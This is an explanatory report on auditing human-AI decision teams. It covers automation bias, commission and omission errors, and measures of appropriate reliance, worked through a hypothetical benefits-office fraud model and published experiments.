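# Auditing human-AI teams: automation bias, reliance and feedback loops

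## Automation bias and what an audit of a human-AI team examines

Many organizations leave a decision to a person but first show that person a computer's recommendation. For example, a doctor may read a scan that software has already marked, or a welfare officer may see a fraud score beside a claim. The person and the AI system form a human-AI team that produces one decision, and the person can accept or reject the system's output. Automation bias is the tendency to favor an automated system's output over contrary information, even when the contrary information is correct. Psychologists began to study it under that name in the 1990s, mostly in aircraft cockpits. An audit of a human-AI team examines the team's decisions for this bias and for the opposite error of ignoring good advice.

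A hypothetical benefits office shows why testing the AI system alone is not enough. The office receives 1,000 claims, 20 of them fraudulent, and its model correctly classifies 90 percent of both the honest and the fraudulent claims. It therefore flags 18 of the frauds and 98 of the 980 honest claims. One officer stops payment on every flagged claim, so 98 honest people lose their money. A second officer, tired of false alarms, clears all 116 flagged claims and stops no fraud. A third opens each flagged file, clears 90 of the 98 honest claimants and still stops 16 of the frauds. The model is 90 percent accurate in all three cases. The overall accuracy of the decisions is also a poor guide, because the second officer gets 980 claims right and the first only 900, even though the second stops no fraud.

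The officer's signature also does not prove that a person made the decision. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), argues that when an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated. The briefing borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this. In its welfare example, an eligibility system should pass a case to a person when, say, income records conflict with the income a claimant declared. Many systems have no mechanism for doing so, so the office cannot count on hard cases being flagged.

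### The basic terms

An officer who stops an honest claimant's payment because the score was high makes a commission error, which means acting on wrong advice from the system. An officer who passes one of the two unflagged frauds, even though the file contains the evidence, makes an omission error, which means missing a problem because the system did not flag it. An auditor can trace commission errors through the records, which hold both the recommendation and the action, but an omission error looks like an ordinary approved claim until somebody checks it for another reason.

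*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses the same pair of terms. One of its cases involves no AI. A faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement. People accepted the system's figures despite substantial evidence against them, which meant accepting the unlikely idea that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves.

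Complacency is closely related to automation bias. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army, quotes an older definition of it as a state with "a low index of suspicion". The word usually describes poor monitoring of a system that has worked well so far, while automation bias describes how people weigh the system's output when they make decisions. Omission errors occur in both, and researchers do not always distinguish between the two.

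An audit has to distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is a person's attitude toward the system, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is behavior, measured by whether the person's decisions follow the system's advice. People's behavior can contradict the trust they report. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulator trials in which a cockpit display falsely announced an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other indicators of a real fire. Almost all of the pilots shut down the engine anyway, then wrote on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. An audit based only on the questionnaires would have missed their reliance on the display.

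Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Appropriate reliance means telling correct advice from wrong advice and acting accordingly. Researchers have proposed several formulas for measuring it. The share of recommendations that staff accept, a popular shortcut, is of little use without knowing which recommendations were right.

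### Where the ideas come from

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) described the underlying problem before most workplaces had computers that gave advice. In chemical plants and other process industries, engineers automated whatever they could and left the operator to watch the controls and take over in an emergency. Operators who only watch lose the manual skill they need in an emergency. They also lose their running sense of what the plant is doing. Manual operators used to build up that sense by coming into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift. Bainbridge also noted from earlier vigilance studies that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens.

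Bainbridge pointed out that a company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If the computer weighs more factors, faster, than a person can follow, the person can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this kind of checking "an impossible task". The benefits officer has a better chance, because the officer can open the file and may find a letter or a payslip that the model never processed. The value of a human check depends a good deal on whether such outside information exists. Bainbridge also doubted the value of compulsory logs, a remedy auditors still encounter, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

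In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley sorted how people deal with automation into four categories. Use means that operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, which they said is commonly caused by false alarms that occur when designers set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the condition is. The benefits office has this problem. Its model is right nine times in ten, yet 98 of its 116 flags are on honest people, because honest claimants outnumber fraudsters 49 to one. An officer who learns that most flags are wrong has a fair reason to stop reading them.

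In the remaining category, abuse, designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance. For example, a manager might install the fraud model and then allow two minutes per file. This category lets an audit attribute part of the fault to designers and managers rather than to the person reviewing the files. If no one could have read the file in the time allowed, a high rate of commission errors is evidence of a problem with the manager's staffing plan.

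In ordinary speech, misuse can also mean using a system for a purpose its makers did not build it for, which Parasuraman and Riley's category does not capture well. Kahn and colleagues discuss Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance feature that requires the driver's constant attention. In the first fatal US crash involving Autopilot, in 2016, the driver had been watching a movie. US regulators later found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. Those drivers relied too much on the system's steering, and they also used a driver-assistance feature as if it could drive the car by itself. Lee and See define misuse as failures that occur when people inadvertently violate the assumptions behind the automation, which covers both overreliance and use for an unintended purpose.

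An auditor has to test for the two meanings differently. Suppose the vendor built the fraud score to decide which claims staff should review first, but the office treats a high score as grounds for stopping payment. The office would be misusing the score even if its officers judged each one sensibly. An auditor can find this without an experiment by comparing the vendor's stated purpose with the office's actual procedure. To detect over-reliance on individual outputs, the auditor needs an experiment, or at least a set of cases with known answers.

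### The flight-simulation experiments

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka coined the term "automation bias" in 1996. *Automation Bias*, a study they published with colleagues two years later, looked at airline-type cockpits with computer displays. It defined the bias by its results, the omission and commission errors that arise when people use automated cues "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Counting these errors doesn't show that automation caused them, because people also miss things when they work without a computer. To show that, an experiment needs a comparison group that faces the same events without the automation.

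*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment of that kind, which she published with Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half also had a monitoring aid that announced these events and recommended which button to press. The experimenters told this group that the gauges and map were always accurate but the aid was not. Of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction for the other six.

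On the six unannounced events, the students with the aid missed 2.44 on average, or 41 percent. Students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3 percent. The aided group also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, about 65 percent, although a glance at a gauge they knew to be accurate would have exposed the error. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and one student followed none. (Skitka's discussion puts the aided group's accuracy on the unannounced events at 65 percent, but her own averages give 59.)

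The aided students still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided group. They got about eleven more events right than the unaided group when the aid was right, and about six fewer on the twelve events where it failed. If the aid had failed on roughly a fifth of events and the students had kept responding to it in the same way, their advantage would have disappeared. That figure is rough, because they might well have grown warier of a worse aid. A single average from a trial therefore depends on how often the AI was wrong during that trial, and may not carry over to a month when it is wrong more often.

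The experiment is also evidence against the common practice of multiplying a system's miss rate by a reviewer's to estimate how many problems will get past both. The reviewer's attention must not depend on the system for this to work. Only then, if each misses one problem in ten, should one in a hundred get past both. Based on the unaided group's performance, 0.18 events per hundred should have got past both student and aid, but the actual figure was more than thirteen times higher. The National Academies' *Identification and Mitigation of Bias in Human-AI Teams* (2022) concludes from a range of such studies that people take in the AI's recommendation and then gather information to agree or disagree with it, so they work in series with the system rather than as a second, parallel check. When the system is wrong, the chapter reports, people are 30 to 60 percent more likely to err than with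 no advice.

Students on a simple simulator differ greatly from airline crews or benefits officers, and an aid that fails on twelve events in little more than an hour is poor by the standards of working equipment, so the size of the effect could easily be different elsewhere. The comparison is still sound because both groups faced identical events.

### Why people defer to the machine

The oldest explanation for automation bias is that people accept recommendations to save themselves the work of searching for evidence. Dzindolet and colleagues cite a study in which pilots who received a poor flight plan from a computer explored fewer alternatives than pilots who received none. In their own experiments, volunteers looked at photographs of terrain for about three-quarters of a second each and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. When people saw a detection program's verdict before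 answering, they erred on 27 percent of the pictures that the program got wrong and 13 percent of those it got right. In related experiments, people saw the verdict only after answering. They were offered payment for correct answers and could choose whether to be paid on their own record or the program's. Among those who knew that the program had done far better, 81 percent chose their own record.

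Dzindolet and colleagues read this as a sign that people tend to over-rely on advice shown first and under-rely on advice shown afterwards. The comparison, which they call indirect, is weaker than it looks because one set of experiments measured errors on pictures and the other measured a choice about payment. Even so, an auditor has reason to record when the score appears on the officer's screen.

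Another possible explanation is that people believe the computer knows better. In Skitka's experiment, students who thought the aid made their responses more accurate made more errors of both kinds. But the students as a group underrated the aid, estimating on average that its instructions were correct 82 percent of the time when the true figure was 94 percent. They still followed most of the wrong instructions, so exaggerated faith in the aid cannot fully explain their errors.

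Divided attention probably accounts for part of the rest. Parasuraman and Riley list workload among the factors that affect how well people monitor automation, and the joystick task in Skitka's simulator demanded constant attention. Students with the aid tracked no better than the unaided group and found the work just as hard.

Shared responsibility is the explanation with the strongest statistical support in Skitka's data, but it also faces some of the most awkward evidence. People tend to make less effort when a group shares a task, and under this explanation they treat the computer as a member of the group. Students' agreement that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" correlated with commission errors at 0.66, where 1 is a perfect correlation. But they answered that question after the flights, so some may have been describing what they had done. Skitka then compared 48 pairs of students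 with 48 students who worked alone. Pairs should have done worse if sharing a task reduces effort, or better if a second person helps catch mistakes, but Skitka found no difference in either kind of error.

The same experiment also tested ways to reduce these errors. Telling students that they must verify every instruction had no reliable effect, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" on the screen. Students who received an explanation of the two errors and their causes followed fewer wrong instructions (2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 under the usual training), but they missed just as many unannounced events.

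Some causes lie in the officer's workplace rather than in their judgement. The EDPS points out that staff may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if its recommendation later proves correct. An officer with this fear might distrust the score, read the whole file, reach the right answer, and still sign the wrong one. Training in automation bias would not help this officer. Laws that require a human reviewer can fail for the same reason if the reviewer has no real authority.

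### The three questions of an audit

An audit has to examine how people respond when the advice is correct. In the benefits office, the model was correct about the 18 frauds it flagged and the 882 honest claims it passed. Auditors sometimes look only for model errors that the staff caught. By that measure, an officer who clears every flag does very well, because all 98 honest claimants who were wrongly flagged are cleared. The same officer also clears the 18 frauds, which auditors will miss unless they count the correct advice that staff rejected.

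The auditor next examines how people respond when the advice is wrong, which covers the 98 false flags and the two missed frauds. This requires ground truth, meaning the correct answer, established independently of the AI and of the person under test. The auditor also needs some record of how the same people decide without advice, to separate automation bias from the difficulty of the cases. Wrong advice becomes rarer as systems improve, so ordinary casework may offer few chances to observe how people respond to it. An auditor can plant wrong recommendations, but this carries some risk. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would then stop trusting it.

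Last, an audit examines how people's responses affect later decisions. When an officer stops an honest claimant's payment and no one investigates, the file may enter the office's records as a fraud. The two frauds that nobody flagged enter as honest claims. If the office later retrains its model on those records, the new model learns the old mistakes, and comparing its output with the records will make it look more accurate than it is.

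The officers also change over time. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Similarly, a benefits office that installs a fraud score this year has staff who learned to judge claims without one. An audit may find that they are good at catching the model's errors, but that finding may not apply to their successors, who may never have had to judge a claim unaided.

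## How reliance is defined and measured

Suppose an auditor takes 100 closed benefit claims, knows the correct outcome of each, and asks an officer to judge them as eligible or not eligible. In what researchers call a two-step design, the officer answers alone, sees the AI's recommendation, and answers again. Suppose the officer's first answer and the AI's recommendation are both right on 56 claims and both wrong on 6. Only the AI is right on another 24, and the officer switches to its answer on 18 of them. Only the officer is right on the remaining 14, and keeps the original answer on 7 of them. The officer never changes an answer that matches the AI's.

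The officer alone gets 70 claims right and the AI alone gets 80. The team's final answers are right on 81 (56 plus 18 plus 7), one more than the AI alone. The team therefore achieves complementarity, which means doing better than both the person alone and the AI alone. The final answers match the AI's on 87 claims.

### Trust scores and agreement rates

The auditor could ask the officer how much they trust the system, but the answer may only partly predict the officer's behavior. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores on a trust scale correlated at 0.425 with their tendency to follow the AI's advice, so the scores accounted for only about 18 percent of the variation in following. Participants who used the underlying evidence in their decisions tended to score lower, while those who used the AI's explanations tended to score higher.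 An auditor who treated low trust as a warning sign might therefore single out the people who check the evidence most.

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) points out that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a client who distrusts a bank's adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option.

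Even a trust score that predicted behavior perfectly would not measure whether people followed the right advice. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people who trusted the AI more accepted more of its correct advice, but also more of its wrong advice. Training that raised trust could therefore improve decisions on some claims and worsen them on others.

The agreement rate, here 87 percent, measures behavior but has a similar defect. On 62 of those 87 claims, the officer had given the AI's answer before seeing it. The switch fraction counts only the 38 claims on which the officer and the AI first disagreed. The officer switched to the AI's answer on 25 of them, or 66 percent. But this figure gives the 18 good switches and the 7 bad ones equal weight. Another officer with the same first answers, who also switched 25 times, could get anywhere from 67 to 93 claims right, depending on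 which 25 they switched.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a comparison of the US Military Academy with the general public, notes that switching rates and trust questions do not capture the consequences of automation bias. The researchers also counted errors. In one sample, people rejected correct advice 718 times and accepted wrong advice 143 times. In the other, they rejected correct advice 229 times and accepted wrong advice 20 times. An audit that looked only for automation bias would have missed the more common error, rejecting correct advice. Raw counts also depend on how many chances people had to make each error, so a useful measure has to divide each count by that number.

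### Three views of the same decisions

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance through behavior, selected from 729 results from 2018 onward in two research databases. It sorts the definitions in those studies into three views: traditional, appropriateness and dominance. The table applies each view to the officer's 100 claims.

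| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Claims | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 6 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
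| Wrong | Right | Right | 18 | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 7 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 7 | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | 56 | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

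Ten of the 22 studies take the traditional view, which ignores the first answer and counts every final answer as appropriate unless it is over-reliance or under-reliance. The AI was wrong on 20 claims and the officer's final answer agreed with it on 13, an over-reliance rate of 65 percent. But on 6 of those 13, the officer had made the same mistake before seeing any advice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) regard this as the main problem with the traditional view, because a single AI-assisted answer does not show what the person would have decided alone.

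The total across cells can also improve while the part that matters for safety does not. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested AI advice with and without written explanations. The explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A report giving only the overall score would suggest that explanations helped people catch the AI's errors.

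Another ten studies use the appropriateness view, which comes from Schemmer and colleagues. It excludes the 62 claims on which the officer and the AI initially agreed and covers what happened on the other 38.

Only two studies take the dominance view, which Cabitza and colleagues proposed in 2023. It keeps all eight patterns and distinguishes the technology's beneficial influence on the person from its harmful influence. Its labels can be confusing. For example, the 18 claims on which the officer rightly deferred to the AI count as "beneficial over-reliance", although the AI's advice was correct.

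The dominance view uses odds ratios set out by Casolin and colleagues. The ratio for automation bias divides the odds that, on any given claim, the officer gave up a right answer for wrong advice (7 to 93) by the odds that the officer kept a right answer against wrong advice (also 7 to 93). The result is 1, and anything above 1 indicates harmful dominance. A second ratio, for harmful aversion to the AI, likewise compares the odds for the 6 claims on which the officer clung to a wrong answer with those for the 18 on which the officer accepted the correction. It comes to 0.29, and anything below 1 indicates a beneficial influence. The first result means that the officer lost half of the right answers that the AI contradicted, though a reader could easily take it as a sign that nothing is wrong.

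These views produce very different figures under the same name. The officer's over-reliance is 65 percent if the auditor divides 13 by the 20 wrong recommendations. It is 50 percent if the auditor divides the 7 right answers that wrong advice overturned by the 14 it could have overturned. Raees and Papangelis give a third formula, which divides the same 7 by all 38 initial disagreements and yields 18 percent. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of computer-aided pathology, cites a 2012 review that measured automation bias through "negative consultations", meaning correct first judgments that wrong advice overturned. The officer's 7 overturned answers fit that definition. Such differences make it hard to build tests that organizations can share.

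Of the 22 studies, 16 report the accuracy of final decisions, 13 report over-reliance and only 8 report under-reliance. Twenty recruited novices, mostly crowd workers, for tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews or identifying birds, and seven simulated the AI. Researchers have therefore rarely tried these measures on people doing their own jobs, so an auditor should be cautious about using scores from these studies as a standard for trained staff.

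### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

The appropriateness view uses two ratios. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of the person's own errors that correct advice put right:

RAIR = claims where the first answer was wrong, the AI was right and the final answer was right ÷ claims where the first answer was wrong and the AI was right = 18 ÷ 24 = 0.75

Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of the person's right answers that survived wrong advice:

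RSR = claims where the first answer was right, the AI was wrong and the final answer was right ÷ claims where the first answer was right and the AI was wrong = 7 ÷ 14 = 0.5

Both run from 0 to 1. The officer is fairly good at accepting corrections and loses a right answer half the time when the AI contradicts it. (Auditors should take the second formula from Schemmer and colleagues. The version in Raees and Papangelis's appendix has the same expression above and below the line, so it always gives 1.)

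The two ratios need to stay separate. An officer who accepted every recommendation would have a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and one who ignored the AI completely would have the reverse. Both would average 0.5, although the first would get 80 claims right and the second only 70.

Schemmer and colleagues also use the ratios to work out whether a person adds anything to the AI. The person's contribution is the number of right answers kept against wrong advice, and the cost is the number of correct recommendations rejected. The team beats the AI alone if

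RSR × 14 > (1 − RAIR) × 24

For the officer this is 7 > 6, which explains the one-claim margin. The team must also beat the person alone, and it does so by 11 claims, because the AI's advice corrected 18 of the officer's answers and made 7 correct ones wrong.

By their definition, this officer's reliance is appropriate, since they count any combination of RAIR and RSR that produces complementarity. This standard weights all errors equally. If all 7 spoiled answers took benefits away from eligible people, the office might reasonably reject that standard, and the definition allows legal or ethical targets instead.

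A margin of one claim in 100 could also be luck. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate how often people who cannot tell good advice from bad would still appear to improve on the AI. If the AI is right on seven of ten cases and a person follows its advice on a random seven, the person appears to improve on it 18 percent of the time. Claims of complementarity from small trials therefore deserve some suspicion.

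Schemmer and colleagues tested the two ratios in an experiment that shows the advantage of using both. They asked 199 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with a classifier's advice. About half of the participants also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the classifier. RAIR was 30 percent without the highlighting and 39 percent with it, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. RSR was 72 percent without it and 69 percent with it, not a reliable difference. Final accuracy was 54 percent in one group and 56 percent in the other. Nobody could have known from those accuracy figures alone that the highlighting affected the uptake of good advice and left resistance to bad advice about the same.

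Measuring RSR requires many cases in which the advice is wrong. The classifier was right on 86 percent of reviews, so the researchers picked a set on which it was wrong half the time. Participants therefore received much worse advice than the classifier normally gave, and people may well respond differently to better advice. The officer's RSR, by contrast, rests on only 14 of 100 claims, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 23 to 77 percent.

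### Following the AI too often, or on the wrong cases

An office that learns of the officer's RSR of 0.5 might tell its staff to follow the AI less. Whether this would help depends on whether the officer follows the AI too often or too rarely, or follows it on the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these problems, starting from a contradiction in earlier research. When a team does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, the person seems to have followed the AI too rarely. Yet researchers who examined the errors in such teams often found that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which is usually defined as over-reliance.

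Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. The officer's is 25 out of 38, or 66 percent. They then compare the person with an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees the case, the person's answer and the AI's answer, and picks whichever answer is more likely to be right. This gives four scores:

- The baseline is the better of always following the AI and always following the person. Here it is 80.
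- The benchmark is the rational decision-maker's score. If that decision-maker chose correctly in all 38 disagreements, it would be 94. The 6 claims on which both were wrong are out of reach, because the choice is only between the two answers.
- The mis-reliant benchmark is the best possible score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the officer did. Following it 25 times means taking its answer on all 24 claims where only the AI is right, plus one where it is wrong. The score is 93.
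- The team's actual score is 81.

The benchmark is 14 claims above the baseline, and this is the most that the office could gain by combining the officer with the AI. Guo and colleagues express each loss as a share of that gain:

Reliance loss = (94 − 93) ÷ 14 = 0.07

Discrimination loss = (93 − 81) ÷ 14 = 0.86

The remaining 0.07 is the one claim by which the team beat the baseline. On these figures, the team would gain one claim if the officer followed the AI at the ideal rate and twelve from better choices about when to follow it, so telling the officer to be more skeptical would leave most of the problem unsolved.

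Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalyzed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. People followed the AI more often than the ideal rate, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the rational decision-maker gained little from having the participants' answers. An auditor can run this calculation on a small sample first to see whether the team has anything to gain.

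The figure of 94 is high, however, because choosing correctly in every disagreement requires knowing the outcomes in advance. Guo and colleagues call it an upper bound and describe the method as overfitting. For a lower bound, they group similar cases and have the rational decision-maker treat every case in a group the same way.

The choice can change the diagnosis. Suppose the 38 disputed claims are of two recognizable kinds: 20 from people with regular wages, where the AI is right on 18, and 18 from self-employed people, where the officer is right on 12. The best rule is to follow the AI on the wage claims and the officer on the others, which gets 86 claims right in total. Someone who followed the AI 25 times would do best to follow it on all 20 wage claims and 5 of the others, and would expect to get about 84.3 right. The reliance loss is now 0.28 and the discrimination loss 0.56, so following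 the AI too often accounts for a substantial part of the loss, even though the officer's answers are the same as before.

If nothing in the files distinguished one disputed claim from another, the best rule would be to follow the AI on all 38, since it is right on more of them. The officer, who followed it on 25, would then be under-relying. Against the benchmark of 94, which requires following the AI on 24, the officer was over-relying very slightly. An auditor who uses this framework should report both bounds and the information used to group the cases.

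The lower bound can also be unfair to a person who knows things that are not in the files. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) study systems that assign each case to a person or a model. Such a system has to identify where each is stronger, and they show that it cannot do this when the person relies on information it cannot observe. A benchmark built from recorded data has much the same weakness. If the officer telephones claimants and keeps no notes, the auditor's rational decision-maker has less information than the officer.

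### When the AI gets worse

The officer's scores describe an AI whose quality stays constant. A software update or a change in the kind of people who apply could make the AI worse, and the officer might keep following it out of habit. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) proposes a Resilience Stress Test to measure how much of a person's performance survives such a decline and how much of the lost performance returns.

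The test begins with a baseline, q₀, which is performance before the decline. Later performance at time t, q(t), is then divided by it:

p(t) = q(t) ÷ q₀

The deepest loss is 1 minus the lowest value of p. The average loss, L, is the mean of 1 − p(t) over the whole period, counting loss as zero whenever performance is above the baseline. L separates a brief dip from a lasting collapse, even when both have the same lowest point. Liu's summary score, FR, is 1 − L. Recovery is the earliest lasting return to a chosen share of the baseline, such as 90 percent.

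Liu applied the test to public data from five earlier studies with 1,074 participants. The clearest case is a chess experiment in which the AI's accuracy for one group fell from 80 to 20 percent after the twentieth of 30 trials. This group's final choice was a good move 69.6 percent of the time in the ten trials before the drop, 20.8 percent in the next five and 32.8 percent in the last five. Dividing the last two figures by the first, which is the baseline, gives 0.30 and 0.47, so the losses are 0.70 and 0.53, the average loss is about 0.61 and FR is 0.385. Only about 8 percent of the participants whose baseline was high enough to analyze got back to 90 percent of it.

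The players' unaided first answers showed no comparable fall, which links the loss to the advice. But the baseline of 69.6 percent reflected help from a good AI. Players who ignored the AI completely after the change would also have lost that help, so part of the measured loss comes from no longer having good advice, rather than from harm done by bad advice. An auditor can separate the two effects by also comparing the final answers with the unaided ones.

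A second version of the test takes only the cases on which the AI is wrong and compares accuracy before and after the advice. The benefits officer had 20 such claims and was right on 14 of them (70 percent) before seeing the advice and 7 (35 percent) afterwards. In Liu's data, accuracy on these cases fell from 51 to 34 percent among non-experts judging art, and from 51 to 44 percent in a study of dermatology professionals. The tasks and the people both differed, so the smaller fall does not prove that expertise protects against bad advice.

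An officer who ignores the AI gets a perfect score on this measure, because accuracy on the 20 claims where the AI was wrong stays at 70 percent. But the officer also misses all 18 corrections. Liu therefore requires auditors to report the benefit from correct advice alongside the loss from wrong advice. For the original officer, correct advice raised accuracy from 70 to 92.5 percent on the 80 claims where the AI was right. This trade-off occurred in practice in the art study, where participants who did better when the advice was wrong tended to do worse when it was correct, with a correlation of −0.42. The link was weaker in the dermatology study.

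The other two studies show why the first answer and the final outcome both matter. In a trip-planning experiment, final accuracy on cases with wrong advice ranged from 21 to 72 percent across conditions. More complex tasks seemed to make people more vulnerable, but most of the difference in accuracy was already there before anyone saw the advice. In a logical-reasoning experiment, a tutorial helped people who had misjudged their own performance estimate it better, which would look like success if only self-assessment were measured, but their accuracy under wrong advice hardly changed.

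Liu looked at these datasets while developing the method, so the test still needs a trial that someone has planned in advance.

### What each measure needs

| Measure | Needs a first, unaided answer? | Needs ground truth? | Result for the officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | No | No | 87% |
| Switch fraction | Yes | No | 66% |
| Final accuracy | No | Yes | 81% |
| Traditional over-reliance and under-reliance | No | Yes | 65% and 7.5% |
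| RAIR and RSR | Yes | Yes | 0.75 and 0.5 |
| Reliance loss and discrimination loss | Yes | Yes, plus case details for a realistic benchmark | 0.07 and 0.86 (upper bound) |
| Stress test on wrong advice | Yes | Yes | Falls from 70% to 35% |
| Stress test over time | No, but needs a baseline from before the decline | Yes | Not applicable |

Most offices have no record of what their staff would have decided alone. Schoeffer and colleagues show that, for yes/no decisions, an auditor can still calculate how many correct and wrong recommendations staff accepted or rejected, using the AI's accuracy, the agreement rate and the final accuracy. In an example with 100 cases, where these are 80%, 87% and 81%, the officer accepted (80 + 87 + 81 − 100) ÷ 2 = 74 correct recommendations. The officer therefore accepted 13 wrong recommendations, rejected 7 wrong ones and rejected 6 correct ones. The auditor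 cannot tell from these figures that the officer would have got 56 of the 74 right anyway, or that the AI caused only 7 of the 13 errors.

The same arithmetic shows when a low acceptance rate is a warning sign. If an AI is right 80 percent of the time and staff accept fewer than 60 percent of its recommendations, they cannot do better than the AI alone, however skilled they are. They would be overriding it on more than 40 claims in 100, and at most 20 of those overrides could be right because the AI is wrong on only 20 claims.

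An auditor might instead give the same 100 claims to a separate group of officers who work without the AI. If they got 70 right, the auditor would know that the AI had produced a net gain of 11 correct answers. But the auditor could not tell from this comparison that the officers with the AI had corrected 18 wrong answers and changed 7 right answers to wrong ones.

Asking people for a first answer changes the task. Schemmer and colleagues warn that people who have already worked through a case may be less inclined to over-rely on the AI, but may also cling to their first answer. Schoeffer and colleagues plotted the results of an image-classification experiment by Tejeda and colleagues. People followed the AI less, and their final answers were less accurate, when they answered first than when they saw its advice immediately. An officer who normally sees the score on opening the file may therefore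 resist bad advice better in an exercise that asks for a first answer than at work. Schemmer and colleagues suggest training a model on unaided decisions to estimate what the person would have answered, which avoids the interruption but provides an estimate instead of an observed answer.

Losing the ground truth is worse, because the auditor would have only the agreement rate and the switch fraction, which are identical for an officer who gets 67 claims right and one who gets 93. The office's past decisions are a poor substitute for ground truth if staff made them after seeing the AI's score.

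Some work has no single correct answer to compare with. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have developed these measures mostly for classification, where a person accepts or rejects a fixed output. If an AI drafts a decision letter and the officer corrects two sentences but leaves a false one, the officer has accepted some of the advice and rejected the rest. RAIR and RSR apply only if the auditor first breaks the letter into separate claims and checks each one.

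## Experiments with volunteers

Researchers have mostly studied reliance on AI advice in online experiments. They recruit people through a crowdsourcing site, pay them a few dollars, and set them a task with known answers, such as judging whether a review is positive. Some participants see an AI's advice and others work alone. The researchers can choose how often the AI is wrong, and many results depend on that choice.

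### Explanations

A common proposal for preventing over-reliance is to have the AI explain its advice, so that people can reject advice based on bad reasoning. Early tests seemed to support this, because people who saw explained advice made better decisions than people working alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that in nearly all of those tests the AI alone did better than the team. In one study of fake reviews, for example, people alone got 51 percent right, the AI 87 percent and the team 75 percent. Anything that made people copy the AI more often would therefore have raised their scores, whether or not it helped them notice its mistakes.

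Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI about as accurate as the participants. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge beer reviews, judge book reviews or answer law-school admission questions. The AI was right on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the admission questions. Everyone who had the AI saw its recommendation and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. The explanation either highlighted the words that had counted most or, for the admission questions, gave a short written argument. People judging reviews earned a bonus for getting more than 90 percent right, which they could not do by copying the AI.

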